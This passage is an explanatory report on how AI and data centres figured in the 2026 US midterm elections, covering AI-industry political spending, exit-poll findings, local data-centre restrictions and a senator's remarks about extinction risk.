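Winning candidates didn't always adopt their backers' views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he supported the kind of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails" on AI. But Public First helped to elect some people who had already acted on AI, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state AI laws.

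### What the elections showed about AI

In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Few voters had named AI unprompted in pre-election polls, but here the pollsters asked about it directly. The question also combined AI with data centres, which people may dislike because of their electricity bills.

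The clearest evidence that voters acted on their dislike is that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres also helped shape key races. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) cite Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, who both campaigned on the issue and defeated Republicans.

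It is hard to know how much the issue helped them, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. That national swing could also explain why the Republicans Leading the Future supported lost close races. Researchers could compare those candidates with Republicans in similar districts whom the network didn't support, and compare Democrats who campaigned on data centres with similar Democrats who didn't.

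Extinction came up in the elections. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that their own AI could wipe people out. He used the risk of extinction to criticise the billionaires, much as McCoy recommends. Ossoff won easily, but nobody can tell from the result whether that line won him votes.

The elections may have made members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects them to fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, replied that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. That rule favours his side, which can get much of what it wants if Congress does nothing, while a ban on superintelligence requires a law.
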